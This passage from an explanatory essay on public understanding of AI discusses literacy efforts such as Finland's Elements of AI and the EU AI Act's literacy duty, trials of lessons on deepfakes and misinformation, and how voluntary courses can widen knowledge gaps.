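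Oversight that relies on intermediaries still has the bias that makes uneven public awareness a concern. The groups that follow frontier AI closely are mostly based in a few rich countries and staffed by graduates, so they may notice a threat to elections or computer security before they notice a model's effects on call-centre workers in Kenya. Inspection prevents some harms even when public awareness is uneven, but someone still has to decide which harms to look for.

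### Teaching people about AI

Governments can also try to raise awareness directly. The best-known national effort began in Finland in 2018, when the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched a free online course, *Elements of AI*, aiming to teach 1% of Finns the basics. More than a million people worldwide have signed up. In January 2026 the British government set a target of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030.

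Enrolment figures don't measure what people learned. Programmes for workers also miss retired people, who include many of those who have heard least about AI. Lessons on using a chatbot at work may not explain what frontier developers are building or who tests it.

As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate the systems for them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing that duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy training, as part of the proposal that led to the Act's 2026 amendments. Both wordings cover people who work with AI, not citizens in general. The Commission's guidance on the original duty said that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, so compliance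 did not show whether staff had learned anything.

Trials that test people afterwards are more useful, though most of the good ones cover skills related to AI rather than knowledge of frontier AI. In *Digital Literacy Interventions Can Boost Humans in Discerning Deepfakes* (2025), Dominique Geissler, Claire Robertson and Stefan Feuerriegel gave 1,200 Americans different short lessons on spotting fake images. The lessons raised participants' success by up to 13 percentage points without making them distrust real images. However, lessons based on today's visible flaws could become useless once image generators stop producing those flaws.

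The same lesson can work for one group and fail for another. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment* (2020), Andrew Guess and colleagues tested brief tips for recognising false news. The tips made Americans 26.5% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and a well-educated online sample in India 17.5% better. They had no measurable effect on people in a mostly rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media. Testing only the online sample in India would have suggested that the tips worked across the country.

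More teaching can help where a short lesson does not. Sumitra Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021) found that an hour of training at home did not, on average, help 1,224 people in the Indian state of Bihar identify false stories. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Badrinathan and other researchers tested repeated classroom sessions with about 13,500 students in 583 villages in the same state. The students became better at judging information and were still better four months later. Their parents improved too, which suggests that schools could reach some adults who would never sign up for a course.

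Voluntary courses tend to attract people who already have advantages. *Democratizing Education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) examined 68 free online courses from Harvard and MIT. American participants came from richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American, and better-off participants were more likely to finish. A free course on AI could easily widen the knowledge gap in the same way, even if it taught everyone who took it equally well.

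The effect of a course on a whole group is roughly the share of the group it reaches multiplied by how much each person learns. Suppose a course raises scores on an AI test by 20 points, and 10% of graduates and 2% of non-graduates complete it. The average score rises by 2 points for graduates and 0.4 for non-graduates, so the gap grows by 1.6 points. A television item that raised scores by only 2 points but reached 40% of both groups would raise each average by 0.8 points, which is twice the course's effect on non-graduates, and leave the gap unchanged.

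If the purpose is better oversight rather than general education, it may be most valuable to teach the few hundred legislators who will vote on AI bills, and their staff. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says he has spent four years learning about AI from researchers and companies and is "not sure everyone in Congress has been doing the same". Congress has only 535 voting members, so a course for all of them would cost very little, but companies should not teach it.
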